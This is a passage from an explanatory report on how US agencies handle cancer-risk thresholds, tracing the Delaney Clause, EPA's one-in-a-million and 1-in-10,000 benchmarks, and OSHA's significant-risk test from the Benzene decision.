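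After the lawsuits began, the FDA also began to argue that a dye posing only a trivial risk in normal use did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even if high doses caused tumours in laboratory animals. The court treated this as a restatement of the agency's earlier argument. High-dose animal tests were already standard in 1960, and Congress had relied on them when it wrote the clause.

The court answered convincingly who had the power to change the rule, but it did little to defend the rule itself. The judges suggested that the time for Congress to act "may well have arrived". They also declined to say where to draw the line between trivial and other risks, so they neither endorsed nor rejected one in a million. The industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department was troubled by the ruling but opposed the request, partly because the government was still working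 out its own position. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Pesticides and the 1996 law

EPA was meanwhile trying the same approach with pesticides. The law let it set limits for carcinogenic pesticides on raw crops, and processed food could contain residues up to the same limit. But drying grapes or pressing seeds can concentrate a residue. If the residue then exceeded that limit, the law treated it as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. In October 1988 EPA announced that it would permit such residues when the cancer risk was negligible.

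In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a case about the pesticides benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, the Ninth Circuit rejected this policy. The court adopted the reasoning of *Public Citizen v. Young* and quoted a statement from a 1980 textbook co-written by Peter Barton Hutt that the clause "affords no flexibility" once a substance is found to cause cancer. Hutt, whom Rodricks credited with the one-in-a-million standard, had represented the cosmetics industry in *Public Citizen*.

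EPA argued that Congress had not been thinking of pesticides. The judges pointed out that Delaney had proposed his clause partly because the FDA had allowed traces of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. EPA's better argument came from a 1987 National Academy of Sciences study. *Regulating Pesticides in Food* suggested that whether a residue becomes concentrated may have little to do with how dangerous it is, so the law could ban a weak carcinogen in raisins while permitting a stronger one that stayed at its original level. The court left that problem to Congress as well.

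The ruling could also affect fresh produce. Under a separate EPA policy, described in a report by GAO (the audit office of Congress), a pesticide that could not get a limit for processed food also had to lose its limit for the raw crop. A California official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers there used benomyl on about 40 crops that are processed and trifluralin on about 36. The state's Farm Bureau said farmers could probably find substitutes for the four chemicals but were nervous about which pesticides would be next.

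Cross explained in *The Consequences of Consensus* that the Food Quality Protection Act, which Congress passed in August 1996, exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and gave EPA a new standard for them. EPA may permit a residue if there is a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from people's total exposure to it. The FDA had long used almost the same words for the general safety of additives. The Act relaxed the law in part, but also tightened it by mostly ending EPA's ability to weigh a pesticide's benefits against the cancer risk on raw crops.

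The one-in-a-million figure comes from the House Commerce Committee's report on the bill, not from the standard itself. The committee noted that EPA already treated a lifetime cancer risk of that size as negligible and said it expected the agency to continue doing so. A committee report is evidence of what legislators intended but is not law, so EPA can use the figure as guidance but is less firmly bound by it than by the statute.

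### Half a part per billion in packaging

A floor based on one in a million did survive for chemicals that leak into food from packaging. In 1977 the Society of the Plastics Industry asked the FDA to ignore any packaging chemical that a test sensitive to 50 parts per billion could not detect. FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) instead set a much lower limit, based on risk, of 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. That is 1.5 micrograms a day for someone who consumes 3 kilograms of food and drink daily.

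The FDA wanted a limit that would be safe for untested chemicals. It began by ranking 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals by their TD50, the dose that gives cancer to half the animals after allowing for tumours that occur anyway. A lower TD50 means a more potent carcinogen. The potencies formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which the FDA could use to estimate how potent a newly discovered carcinogen was likely to be.

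A simplified version of the calculation uses a straight line from the TD50, where the risk is one in two, down to zero. A risk of 1 in a million is 1/500,000 of that, so the matching dose is the TD50 divided by 500,000. A chemical that makes up 0.5 parts per billion of the diet stays within the target if its TD50 is at least 250,000 parts per billion, or 0.025% of the diet. The FDA found that most of the 477 carcinogens would pose a risk below 1 in a million at 0.5 parts per billion.

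Some carcinogens would still exceed the target, so the FDA also assumed that an untested chemical was very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and an unusually potent one. If one in ten untested chemicals caused cancer and four in ten carcinogens would exceed the target, only 4% of the exempted chemicals would exceed it. The FDA had first considered a limit of 0.05 parts per billion, which gave about an 85% chance of meeting the target even if the chemical was a carcinogen. It settled on 0.5 parts per billion, partly to keep the exemption useful.

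Other proposed limits varied widely. According to Food Safety Magazine, outside scientists suggested in 1987 that a practical limit lay between 0.001 and 5 parts per billion, and a Canadian toxicology centre proposed 1 part per billion in 1990. Packaging companies told the FDA that 0.5 parts per billion was too strict. One respondent wanted it to use the average TD50 of the 477 chemicals, but weak carcinogens would have pulled that average up. If three chemicals have TD50s of 1, 10 and 1,000, the average is 337, although two of the three have far lower TD50s and so are far more potent.

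The limit also leaves a wide margin for harms other than cancer. Among 220 chemicals in two-year feeding studies, only five had toxic effects below 1,000 parts per billion. All five were pesticides, and none had toxic effects below 100 parts per billion, which is 200 times the limit.

*Monsanto v. Kennedy* gave the FDA legal authority to decline to regulate a trivial trace of a substance as a food additive. Some companies argued that the Delaney Clause would then not apply, so even known carcinogens could be exempt. The agency disagreed, citing *Public Citizen v. Young*, and limited the exemption to substances that had not been shown to cause cancer. It also excluded anything manufacturers add to food on purpose.

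The FDA can exempt an untested chemical because the risk would probably be negligible even if the chemical caused cancer, but it cannot exempt a known carcinogen, even one with a demonstrably smaller risk. This gives companies a reason not to test their chemicals. The size of the risk does not explain this difference, which makes sense only as a compromise with the Delaney Clause.

### Red No. 3 and the ban today

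The Delaney Clause is still in force, apart from the change for pesticides. In January 2025 the FDA applied it to Red No. 3, a dye used in food and medicines, after a petition from the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other campaigners (Federal Register, 2025). Two studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of the dye, up to 4% of their diet. The tumours appeared to result from a hormonal change to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Tests in female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs had not found cancer.

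The FDA estimated the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The dose with no harmful thyroid effect in male rats was 35.8 milligrams. The agency described this as a 210-fold margin, although the two figures give about 143. It concluded that the dye met the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", but that it still had to revoke the approval "as a matter of law".

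Red No. 3 was also part of the 1987 lawsuit. The FDA was then investigating whether the tumours arose indirectly, through the rats' hormones, and the court declined to say whether the Delaney Clause would apply if they did. In 2025 the agency said that the clause does not distinguish between carcinogens that damage DNA and those that act in other ways.

The FDA did not apply the flat ban to all uses of Red No. 3 at once. It ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat tumours, but left a separate 1969 approval for food and swallowed medicines in place for another 35 years. The order revoking that approval takes effect for food on 15 January 2027 and for medicines on 18 January 2028. In April 2025 the FDA asked food companies to stop using the dye sooner. If Red No. 3 were a pesticide, regulators would probably have allowed it to stay on food given the same evidence, because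 the 1996 law applies essentially the standard that the FDA said the dye had met.

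## How US environmental law turned one number into a range

Unlike the Delaney Clause, most laws that EPA administers let it weigh risk against cost to some extent. For polluted air, waste sites and drinking water, EPA uses a risk of one in a million as a goal or a starting point and decides case by case how high a risk to accept, usually no higher than about 1 in 10,000. It developed this approach most fully for toxic air pollutants, after losing a lawsuit.

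### The vinyl chloride ruling

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that would provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This standard was hard to interpret for a carcinogen with no known safe dose, such as vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1976 EPA limited vinyl chloride emissions to the lowest level that the best available equipment could achieve. It proposed a stricter limit in 1977 but withdrew the proposal in 1985, saying that no better equipment had appeared.

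The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA had to ban all emissions of such a pollutant and could never consider cost. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). A ban on emissions of every such carcinogen would have ended steelmaking, oil refining and coal-fired power generation, and the judges did not believe that Congress had intended this when no member had mentioned it.

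But the court also rejected EPA's method because the agency had never decided whether the emissions it allowed were safe. During the hearing, the court asked about an imaginary pollutant that was certain to cause harm at 100 parts per million. EPA's lawyer answered that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and the cost of going lower was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

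The court told EPA to set limits in two steps. EPA must first decide what level is "safe" by looking only at health. Safe does not have to mean free of risk, and the agency should consider "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live". The judges gave driving a car and breathing city air as examples, which they took from a Supreme Court ruling on benzene in workplaces. EPA may then set the limit below the safe level, to leave a margin for what scientists do not know, and at this step it may consider cost and technology. Cost therefore cannot justify a limit above the safe level.

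EPA complained in 1989 that the first step made it judge whether a risk was acceptable without considering the benefits of the activity, which anyone would normally consider. The court's own example supports the complaint, since people accept the risk of driving because they want to get somewhere. But the lawyer's answer about 99 parts per million shows why the judges wanted one limit that did not depend on cost.

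### The benzene rule of 1989

The court left EPA to define "safe" in numbers, which EPA did in its 1989 rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. EPA had proposed four tests of acceptable risk. Under one, EPA would weigh all the health evidence case by case. Under another, it would allow no more than one expected cancer a year from each type of source. The other two limited the risk to the most exposed person, one to 1 in 10,000 and the other to 1 in a million. Most commenters wanted either the case-by-case test or the limit of 1 in a million.

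The final rule combined all four. In the first step, EPA applies the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 but also considers the number of people exposed, the number of cancers it expects and the strength of the evidence. A chemical known to cause cancer in people counts for more than one that has caused it only in a few animal tests, even if the calculated risks are equal. In the second step, EPA pursues the goal of 1 in a million and may also consider cost.

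EPA's defence of 1 in 10,000 was weak. It had surveyed the risks Americans ordinarily face and found lifetime risks of premature death from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. The proposed ceiling was within that range and below many common risks, but so were most of the alternatives, because the range covers a factor of a million. Environment Reporter's *Summary of EPA's Intentions to Regulate Benzene* put the average American's lifetime risk of cancer at about 2.5 in 10. An extra 1 in 10,000 would raise that from 25% to 25.01%, but an extra 1 in 1,000 would also look small by comparison. EPA's better reason was consistency, since it had often controlled risks to about 1 in 10,000 or below.

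The table shows what EPA decided for four types of source. The fifth, plants making maleic anhydride, had stopped using benzene.

| Source of benzene | Highest lifetime risk before the rule | Highest lifetime risk after it | Expected cancers after it | Yearly cost of the next control (1988 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | Unchanged | 1 in 300 years | $0.2 million |
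| Storage tanks | 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 25 years | $1.3 million |
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 years | $8.8 million |
| Leaking equipment | 6 in 10,000 | Unchanged | 1 in 5 years | $75 million |

The estimated risks for two of the four remained above the ceiling. EPA accepted them because it thought the emissions had been overestimated and the true risks were close to 1 in 10,000.

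EPA stopped there because of cost. The next control on storage tanks would have prevented one cancer every 100 years, at about $130 million per cancer prevented. For leaking equipment, the figure would have been at least $375 million, even if the control had prevented every remaining case.

EPA also reported that more than 99% of the people living within 50 kilometres of these sources would have a risk of no more than about 1 in a million. That percentage depends partly on how large an area is counted. For the ethylbenzene and styrene plants, EPA modelled only the area within 20 kilometres and estimated that at least 90% of people there were below 1 in a million. The agency expected the share to reach 99% at 50 kilometres, because most of the additional people would live far from the plant.

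### One in a million as a trigger

In the 20 years to 1990, EPA listed only eight hazardous air pollutants, so Congress listed 191 itself. It also required EPA to start with standards based on technology. Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% of their industry, and new plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. Within eight years of setting those standards, EPA must review the remaining risk, which it calls residual risk.

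The 1990 law uses one in a million as a trigger for that second stage. If the technology standards leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, EPA "shall promulgate standards" for that industry. The new standards must provide an ample margin of safety, but the law does not set a risk level for them to achieve. It preserves EPA's interpretation of "ample margin of safety", citing the page of the Federal Register where the 1989 benzene rule begins, so the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 entered the statute only by reference.

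NRDC and a Louisiana group tested this wording in a case about 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. EPA had found that the highest risk to any person from these plants was 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, and that two plants reached that level. In 2006 it readopted the existing standards unchanged. The groups argued that once a risk exceeded the trigger, EPA had to reduce it to one in a million.

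The petitioners lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). The sentence they relied on told EPA to issue standards but did not say how strict those standards should be, which Judge Laurence Silberman called a "glaring omission". Congress had considered a Senate bill with a fixed limit for carcinogens but chose the House version, which gave EPA more discretion. Silberman described one in a million as an "aspirational goal".

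The groups replied that this made the trigger almost meaningless, because EPA could complete the procedure and change nothing. Silberman conceded that on EPA's reading the sentence "lacks substantive force", but thought that requiring a formal rulemaking still imposed a real obligation. EPA must publish and defend its risk estimates, though the air near a plant may get no cleaner. NRDC (2008) responded that the court had upheld a policy "Subjecting Americans to Excessive Cancer Risks".

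The court found EPA's reading reasonable, without holding that it was the only possible one, and deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court's *Chevron* doctrine at the time required such deference when a statute was ambiguous. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in 2024 but left in place earlier decisions that relied on it.

### From an air concentration to a lifetime risk

As an example of how EPA reaches a decision, suppose a factory emits benzene and a computer model estimates that the highest long-term concentration at any nearby home is 4 micrograms per cubic metre.

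EPA also needs the unit risk of benzene, or its risk per microgram. EPA's *Benzene (CASRN 71-43-2)* (2003), which contains a cancer assessment EPA revised in January 2000, gives a range of 2.2 to 7.8 in a million. The data come from leukaemia deaths among factory workers, and the unit risk is a range because scientists disagree about how much benzene was in the air those workers breathed. Both ends are best estimates, which is unusual for EPA.

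Multiplying the concentration by the unit risk gives the lifetime risk:

4 × 2.2 in a million = 8.8 in a million

4 × 7.8 in a million = 31 in a million

Both results are above one in a million, so EPA must issue further standards for this type of factory if the risk remains above that level under its technology standards. Both are also below 100 in a million, so EPA would presume that the risk is acceptable. The risk would reach 100 in a million at a concentration of between 13 and 45 micrograms. Lowering the risk to one in a million would require cutting the concentration by 89% to 97%, to between 0.13 and 0.45 micrograms.

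A person who lived at that spot for 10 years, instead of the 70 that EPA assumes, would have about a seventh of the risk, or between 1.3 and 4.5 in a million.

EPA next considers the risk to everyone else. If 10,000 neighbours breathe an average of 0.4 micrograms, the higher unit risk gives them an average risk of 3.1 in a million. That is 0.031 expected cancers over 70 years, or one about every 2,200 years. A filter that halved emissions would prevent one cancer about every 4,500 years. At $100,000 a year, it would cost roughly $450 million per cancer prevented. EPA rejected cheaper protection than that in 1989, so it would probably let this factory stay at 31 times the goal.

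### Waste sites and drinking water

EPA said in 1989 that its method for air pollutants did not apply under any other law, but the same two numbers appear in its work on waste sites and drinking water.

The Superfund programme, which Congress created in 1980, cleans up the most dangerous abandoned waste sites. Its main rulebook, the National Contingency Plan of 1990, treats exposure to a carcinogen as acceptable if the upper-bound lifetime risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Where no other legal standard determines the target, officials start at one in a million, which the plan calls the "point of departure", and may accept a higher risk within the range if that target is impractical. They add the risks from different chemicals and from different routes, such as drinking the water and touching the soil, so ten chemicals at one in a million each total 1 in 100,000.

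In 1991 EPA told its staff that a site with a total cancer risk below 1 in 10,000 would not usually need a clean-up. When EPA does plan a clean-up, it starts with a much stricter target of one in a million. EPA may therefore leave a site with a risk of 9 in 100,000 alone but plan a clean-up for one with a risk of 2 in 10,000. The second site could end up far cleaner than the first, although it was only about twice as dangerous. Kelly's objection that agencies had mistaken a negligible risk for the highest acceptable one applies to the starting target, but not to the decision about whether to act.

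For drinking water, EPA first sets a health goal at which there are "no known or anticipated adverse effects", with a margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. The court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987) describes the goals as non-enforceable. EPA sets the goal at zero for chemicals it considers known or probable carcinogens, so the enforceable limit for these chemicals depends on treatment technology and its cost. EPA uses the risk range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million to check that the limit protects people well enough.

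EPA's goal for benzene in drinking water is zero, and its limit is 5 parts per billion. EPA estimates that drinking water at that limit for a lifetime carries a cancer risk of about 2 to 8 in a million. For air, EPA must determine what level is safe before it considers cost, and the final limit can't be looser than that level. The goal for water is stricter, but EPA can set a limit looser than the goal.

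### What agencies did in 132 decisions

Regulators had been acting on something like this range before EPA wrote it down. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, collected 132 federal decisions on carcinogens for which the agency had estimated the risk before deciding. They recorded the lifetime risk to the most exposed person and, where possible, the expected number of cancer deaths per year. They used the agencies' upper-bound estimates without adjustment because they wanted to know how officials responded to those estimates.

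When the public was exposed to a chemical, agencies always acted if the individual risk was above 4 in 1,000. They never acted if it was below 1 in a million, except in one FDA decision.

Travis and colleagues found that both levels depended on the expected number of deaths. They found no strong link between the number of people exposed and the likelihood of regulation.

| Expected deaths across the exposed population | Agencies always acted above | Agencies did not act below |
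|---|---|---|
| Very few | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| As many as a nationwide exposure could cause | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

The risk level below which agencies did nothing was 100 times lower for the whole country than for a town of 10,000 people. But the country had 23,000 times as many people, so agencies still tolerated far more cancers in total when the risk was spread across the whole population.

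Between the two levels, agencies regulated a chemical when doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved and otherwise did not, although this finding came from only 23 chemicals. The cost depended mainly on whether a substitute existed and whether the industry had already installed the best available equipment. The benzene decisions of 1989 fit this pattern, since the controls that EPA rejected would have cost at least $100 million per cancer case prevented.

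One weakness of the study is that there were no decisions about small groups of the public at high risk. Travis and colleagues used 19 workplace decisions instead, assuming that agencies would protect the public at least as strictly as workers. Another is that nearly all the decisions behind the second table came from the Reagan administration. According to the study, regulators before 1980 generally agreed that one in a million was the floor for any population. Every decision to ignore a higher risk came after 1983, so the more lenient floor for small groups was only a few years old.

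By 1989 that floor, a level of risk that officials had recently begun to leave alone, had become the highest that EPA would formally presume acceptable for the most exposed person near a plant. Travis (1988) called for EPA to go further and adopt a level for mandatory action that varied with population and applied under every law, but EPA kept separate procedures for each statute.

### Ethylene oxide and the revisions of 2025 and 2026

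Whether a risk falls within a range depends on the estimate that regulators use, and that estimate can change. Ethylene oxide is a carcinogenic gas that 89 US plants use to sterilise medical equipment and other products. EPA is now reconsidering both the risk estimate for the gas and its own power to act on that estimate.

EPA reviewed the residual risk from these plants in 2006, found it acceptable and changed nothing. In 2016 it published a new estimate of the gas's potency, and in 2024 it used that estimate in a second review and imposed stricter limits. The largest plants, for example, had to remove 99.99% of the gas leaving their sterilisation chambers. A plant that had previously removed 99.9% would have to cut its emissions from the chambers by 90%.

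In March 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw the limits it had based on risk. Its main argument is that Congress, in the 1990 law, allowed only one residual-risk review for each industry. EPA infers this because the law explicitly requires it to review technology every eight years but doesn't tell it to repeat the risk review.

That argument appears to conflict with what EPA said in 2006, when commenters asked it to allow for the possibility that people would build homes closer to the plants. EPA replied that it did not have to, because it could revisit any rule if new evidence justified it. It now says it was referring to technology reviews. If EPA is right about the law, an industry that passed its only risk review on an outdated potency estimate could keep a risk above 1 in 10,000 unless better technology gave the agency a reason to tighten the standards.

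EPA also proposes to stop relying on the 2016 potency estimate. According to an internal memorandum from 2019, another plausible statistical model could make the estimate up to two times lower, using the central estimate instead of the upper bound could make it up to three times lower, and both changes together could make it up to five times lower. With a fivefold reduction, a plant with a calculated risk of 3 in 10,000, three times the ceiling, would have a calculated risk of 6 in 100,000, below the ceiling, without emitting any less gas.

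The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that worst-case assumptions can overstate cancer risks by several orders of magnitude. The possible error in ethylene oxide's estimated potency is much smaller, though assumptions about exposure could add to it. A central estimate may well be more accurate, but EPA's 1989 rule described the calculated risk as an upper bound. Switching to central estimates while keeping the ceiling at 1 in 10,000 would in effect loosen it.

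The proposal would lower costs and, in EPA's view, help protect the supply of sterile medical devices. IHMM (2026), an institute for hazardous materials managers, noted that EPA also acknowledges that emissions would rise and harm people's health. In July 2025 President Trump had already exempted many plants from the 2024 rule for two years beyond its deadlines.

EPA also carried out a second risk review for chemical plants in 2024. Gardiner (2026) reported in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* that the administration had since exempted scores of these plants and was rewriting the rule.

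People who live near these plants now also have more difficulty finding out where their risk falls in the range. Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that EPA had left cancer risk estimates out of its latest national air pollution data, after publishing them for more than two decades. In 2023 the Union of Concerned Scientists used EPA's risk data to identify 23 sterilisation plants whose emissions contributed to an elevated cancer risk. EPA still publishes the pollution figures, but people must now calculate the risk themselves to compare it with one in a million or 1 in 10,000.

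## The Benzene decision and the significant-risk test for US workplaces

EPA limits benzene in the air outside a factory, and OSHA limits it inside. Before OSHA sets or tightens a limit on any toxic substance, it must show that workers would otherwise face a "significant" risk. That requirement comes from Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion (1980) in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, which lawyers call the Benzene decision. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike down OSHA's benzene limit, but they disagreed about why.

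### A limit without a risk estimate

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, a separate provision requires OSHA to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer "material impairment of health", even after a working life of regular exposure.

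In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing consensus limit for benzene of 10 parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour day. In 1974 NIOSH, the agency's research arm, thought this was low enough to prevent blood disorders but was not yet sure that benzene caused leukaemia. It was sure by 1976, and the next year it reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers at two Ohio factories, although it wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been below 15 parts per million. In May 1977 OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 part per million, which a court blocked. It issued a permanent limit at the same level in February 1978.

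Under its general policy for carcinogens, OSHA presumed that no dose was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as it could without ruining the industry. When it proposed the new benzene limit, it therefore asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible level, rather than whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

There was little evidence on whether low exposure to benzene causes leukaemia. Dow Chemical had studied 594 workers and found three deaths from leukaemia, when 0.2 would have been expected, among people who had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 parts per million. But Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and none of the workers with much higher exposures had died of leukaemia.

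An industry witness estimated, on cautious assumptions, that existing exposures would kill at most two people every six years in a workforce of about 30,000. OSHA rejected the figure, saying that the data were too poor to relate dose to risk but that the benefits of a lower limit were still "likely to be appreciable". OSHA estimated that the rule would reduce exposure for 35,000 workers and cost $266 million in equipment, roughly $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million in each later year. If the witness was right, the recurring costs alone came to about $100 million for each death prevented.

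The witness's estimate of two deaths every six years was less reassuring as a measure of individual risk. It amounts to 15 deaths over 45 years, or 1 for every 2,000 workers, which is half the level OSHA later adopted as its benchmark. The estimate was also an average over a workforce in which many people breathed far less benzene than the legal limit of 10 parts per million, so somebody who spent a whole career at that limit would have run a larger risk.

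### The duty to find a significant risk

Stevens began with the definition of a standard. If standards exist to provide safe employment, OSHA must find that a workplace is unsafe before issuing one. A safe workplace can still carry some risk, just as people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. OSHA must therefore find that workers face a significant risk and that a change in practices would eliminate or reduce it.

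Stevens found support elsewhere in the Act, which requires OSHA to give priority to the most urgent hazards and to explain why a new rule is better than the consensus standard it replaces. Congress had also softened the provision on toxic materials. The original wording was that no employee would suffer "any" impairment of health. After Senator Peter Dominick asked whether that covered mosquito bites in Florida, the Senate changed "any" to "material".

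OSHA had not followed its own theory consistently either. Its policy implied that some workers would be at risk where benzene was below 0.5 parts per million, but it required no medical examinations there because it judged that the small benefit did not justify the cost.

Stevens also worried about the consequences of OSHA's reading. NIOSH had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and OSHA had tentatively decided that the evidence against 269 of them was conclusive. Under the cancer policy, OSHA could require employers to reduce exposure to each one to the lowest feasible level, however small the risk. Stevens thought a law granting so much power might be unconstitutional, so he preferred a reading that avoided the problem.

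He then placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million "more likely than not" posed a significant risk. The agency had instead required industry to prove that a safe level of benzene existed, which everyone agreed was impossible. The Court also rejected OSHA's ban on skin contact with liquid benzene, because the agency had assumed rather than shown that small doses caused cancer and that enough benzene passed through the skin to matter.

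Stevens wrote that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require medical checks for workers exposed below the limit, which would show whether the limit was too high. A Department of Justice brief describes a later case in which medical experts unanimously recommended such checks for workers in cottonseed mills, partly to gather the evidence for an accurate estimate of their risk.

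### One in a billion and one in 1,000

Stevens left OSHA to decide which risks were significant because he did not want the test to be a "mathematical straitjacket". He gave two illustrations. If the odds of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water were one in a billion, the risk clearly would not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant.

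The petrol risk of one in a thousand is a million times the one in a billion risk from a drink of water, and Stevens gave no guidance on anything in between. The two also measure different things, because the smaller risk comes from a single drink and the larger from repeated exposure. Five drinks a day for 45 years is about 82,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, they add up to a risk of about 1 in 12,000, which is a twelfth of the petrol risk but about 80 times the one in a million lifetime risk that the FDA treats as negligible. Stevens presumably chose an obviously tiny number without doing this sum, but the result makes his smaller figure a poor guide to when a risk becomes insignificant.

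Stevens's upper illustration became the basis of OSHA's policy, although only he, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart endorsed it. Justice Lewis Powell provided a fourth vote for the significant-risk requirement but did not join the part of the opinion that set out the illustrations and the burden of proof.

### The other opinions

Burger wrote separately to stress that judges should leave policy to the agency once it had made the required findings. He also cited *Alabama Power*, the air pollution case on trivial risks, and wrote that OSHA had authority to leave such risks unregulated.

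Powell read the record more favorably to OSHA than Stevens did. OSHA had said that the hazards of benzene justified the "substantial costs" of its rule, and Powell thought this amounted to finding a significant risk, if the evidence supported it. He would not have required a numerical estimate where no known method could produce a reasonable one. But he concluded, while calling the case close, that OSHA had not proved the risk was significant.

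Powell would also have required costs to bear a reasonable relation to benefits. He argued that an agency that ignored cost would misallocate resources and leave workers less safe overall. OSHA's figures for benzene illustrate this. The initial cost was $1,390 for each worker protected in rubber manufacturing and $82,000 for each of 300 workers in oil refining, so the cost of protecting one refinery worker could have covered 59 rubber workers.

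Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on constitutional grounds. He argued that Congress may leave details to an agency but must make the basic policy choices. In his view, the phrase "to the extent feasible" gave OSHA no guidance on how strictly to limit a carcinogen with no known safe level. He called this requirement a "legislative mirage" that appeared to some members of Congress but not to others. He would have struck down the provision as it applied to such substances, leaving OSHA to choose between a completely safe limit and no limit until Congress acted.

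Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by three colleagues. He argued that phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" are routine in regulatory laws, and that the Court had never before used one to override a more specific command. The specific command here was Congress's instruction that OSHA protect every employee from material impairment as far as feasible.

Marshall also thought that the new test required evidence that might not exist. Leukaemia can appear anywhere from 2 to more than 20 years after exposure to benzene, and employers had rarely measured the air that long ago. Few had needed to bring levels down to near 10 parts per million until recently, so direct evidence on lower exposures would be unavailable for the foreseeable future. He argued that if courts insisted on a number, OSHA would either be unable to act or have to "deceive the public" with speculative assumptions.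 Marshall was confident that the test would not last, but it is still in force.

### How well the statute supports the test

The legislative history supports Marshall's position. The bill already defined a standard when senators complained that the bill demanded absolute safety, and none of them suggested that the definition solved the problem. Instead, they limited the strict provision to toxic substances and harmful physical agents, added the word "material" and reworded the feasibility condition.

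"Material" does not set a threshold for risk either. It most naturally describes how serious an illness must be, and leukaemia is serious whether the chance of getting it is one in ten or one in a billion. Stevens replied that Dominick had also worried about small chances of serious harm, such as a bus driver's risk of a crash. That is true, but Dominick's concern shows only that Congress did not expect perfect safety, which the feasibility condition already ruled out.

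Stevens had a good answer to Marshall's complaint that he had left the law's strict provision with no effect. Under Stevens's interpretation, OSHA must still choose the most protective feasible standard once it has found a significant risk. His point about the 0.5 level was also sound, because an agency obliged to remove every risk it feasibly could would not have skipped medical checks merely because they did little good.

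The plurality's reading is a sensible limit on OSHA's power, which would otherwise allow any standard that did not ruin an industry, but Congress probably did not intend it. It also does not fully resolve Rehnquist's objection, because "significant" gives OSHA little more guidance than "feasible" about how much risk is too much.

Another weakness of the "more likely than not" rule is that, taken literally, it can leave a chemical with a high expected death toll unregulated. Suppose scientists think there is a 40% chance that a chemical kills 5 in every 1,000 workers and a 60% chance that it is harmless. The expected toll is 2 in 1,000, twice OSHA's later benchmark, but the rule would prevent regulation because the chemical is probably harmless. OSHA can often avoid this result by making cautious assumptions, but the outcome then depends on which assumptions a court considers reputable.

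### OSHA's benchmark and the new benzene limit

In the standards it wrote after 1980, OSHA used the higher of Stevens's two example risks, 1 in 1,000, as its benchmark for risk over a 45-year career. Stevens had written only that a reasonable person might take such a risk seriously, and OSHA has never treated all risks below the benchmark as insignificant.

By 1987 the evidence on benzene was much stronger. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), a study in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared leukaemia deaths with each worker's cumulative exposure, in parts per million multiplied by years. Workers with a total below 40 died of leukaemia at about the normal rate. The rate was 3 times normal for totals of 40 to 199, 12 times for the next group and 66 times for the most heavily exposed. A worker who spent 45 years at the old limit would reach a total of 450, in the highest group, compared with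 45 at 1 part per million. The figures are imprecise, since even the overall rate could have been from 1.5 to 6.4 times normal.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) again reduced the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, this time with an estimate of the risk. The agency expected about 95 leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit for 45 years, which is 95 times the 1-in-1,000 risk in Stevens's upper illustration. *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), an article in the industrial hygienists' magazine The Synergist, gives OSHA's estimate at the new limit as 10 deaths per 1,000.

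The new limit left a risk ten times the benchmark and a hundred times EPA's presumptive ceiling for people who live near a benzene plant. NIOSH had recommended a limit of 0.1 parts per million, which would have reduced the risk to about 1 in 1,000 if risk is proportional to exposure. OSHA stopped at 1 part per million because it did not think a lower limit was feasible for industry.

### Cotton dust and the role of feasibility

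The Benzene decision left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits, a question the US Supreme Court took up in 1981 in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the Cotton Dust case. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease that had affected up to 30% of the workers in some parts of American mills. Textile companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relation between the costs and benefits of its rule. The Labor Department and two unions replied that Congress had already balanced them when it wrote the Act.

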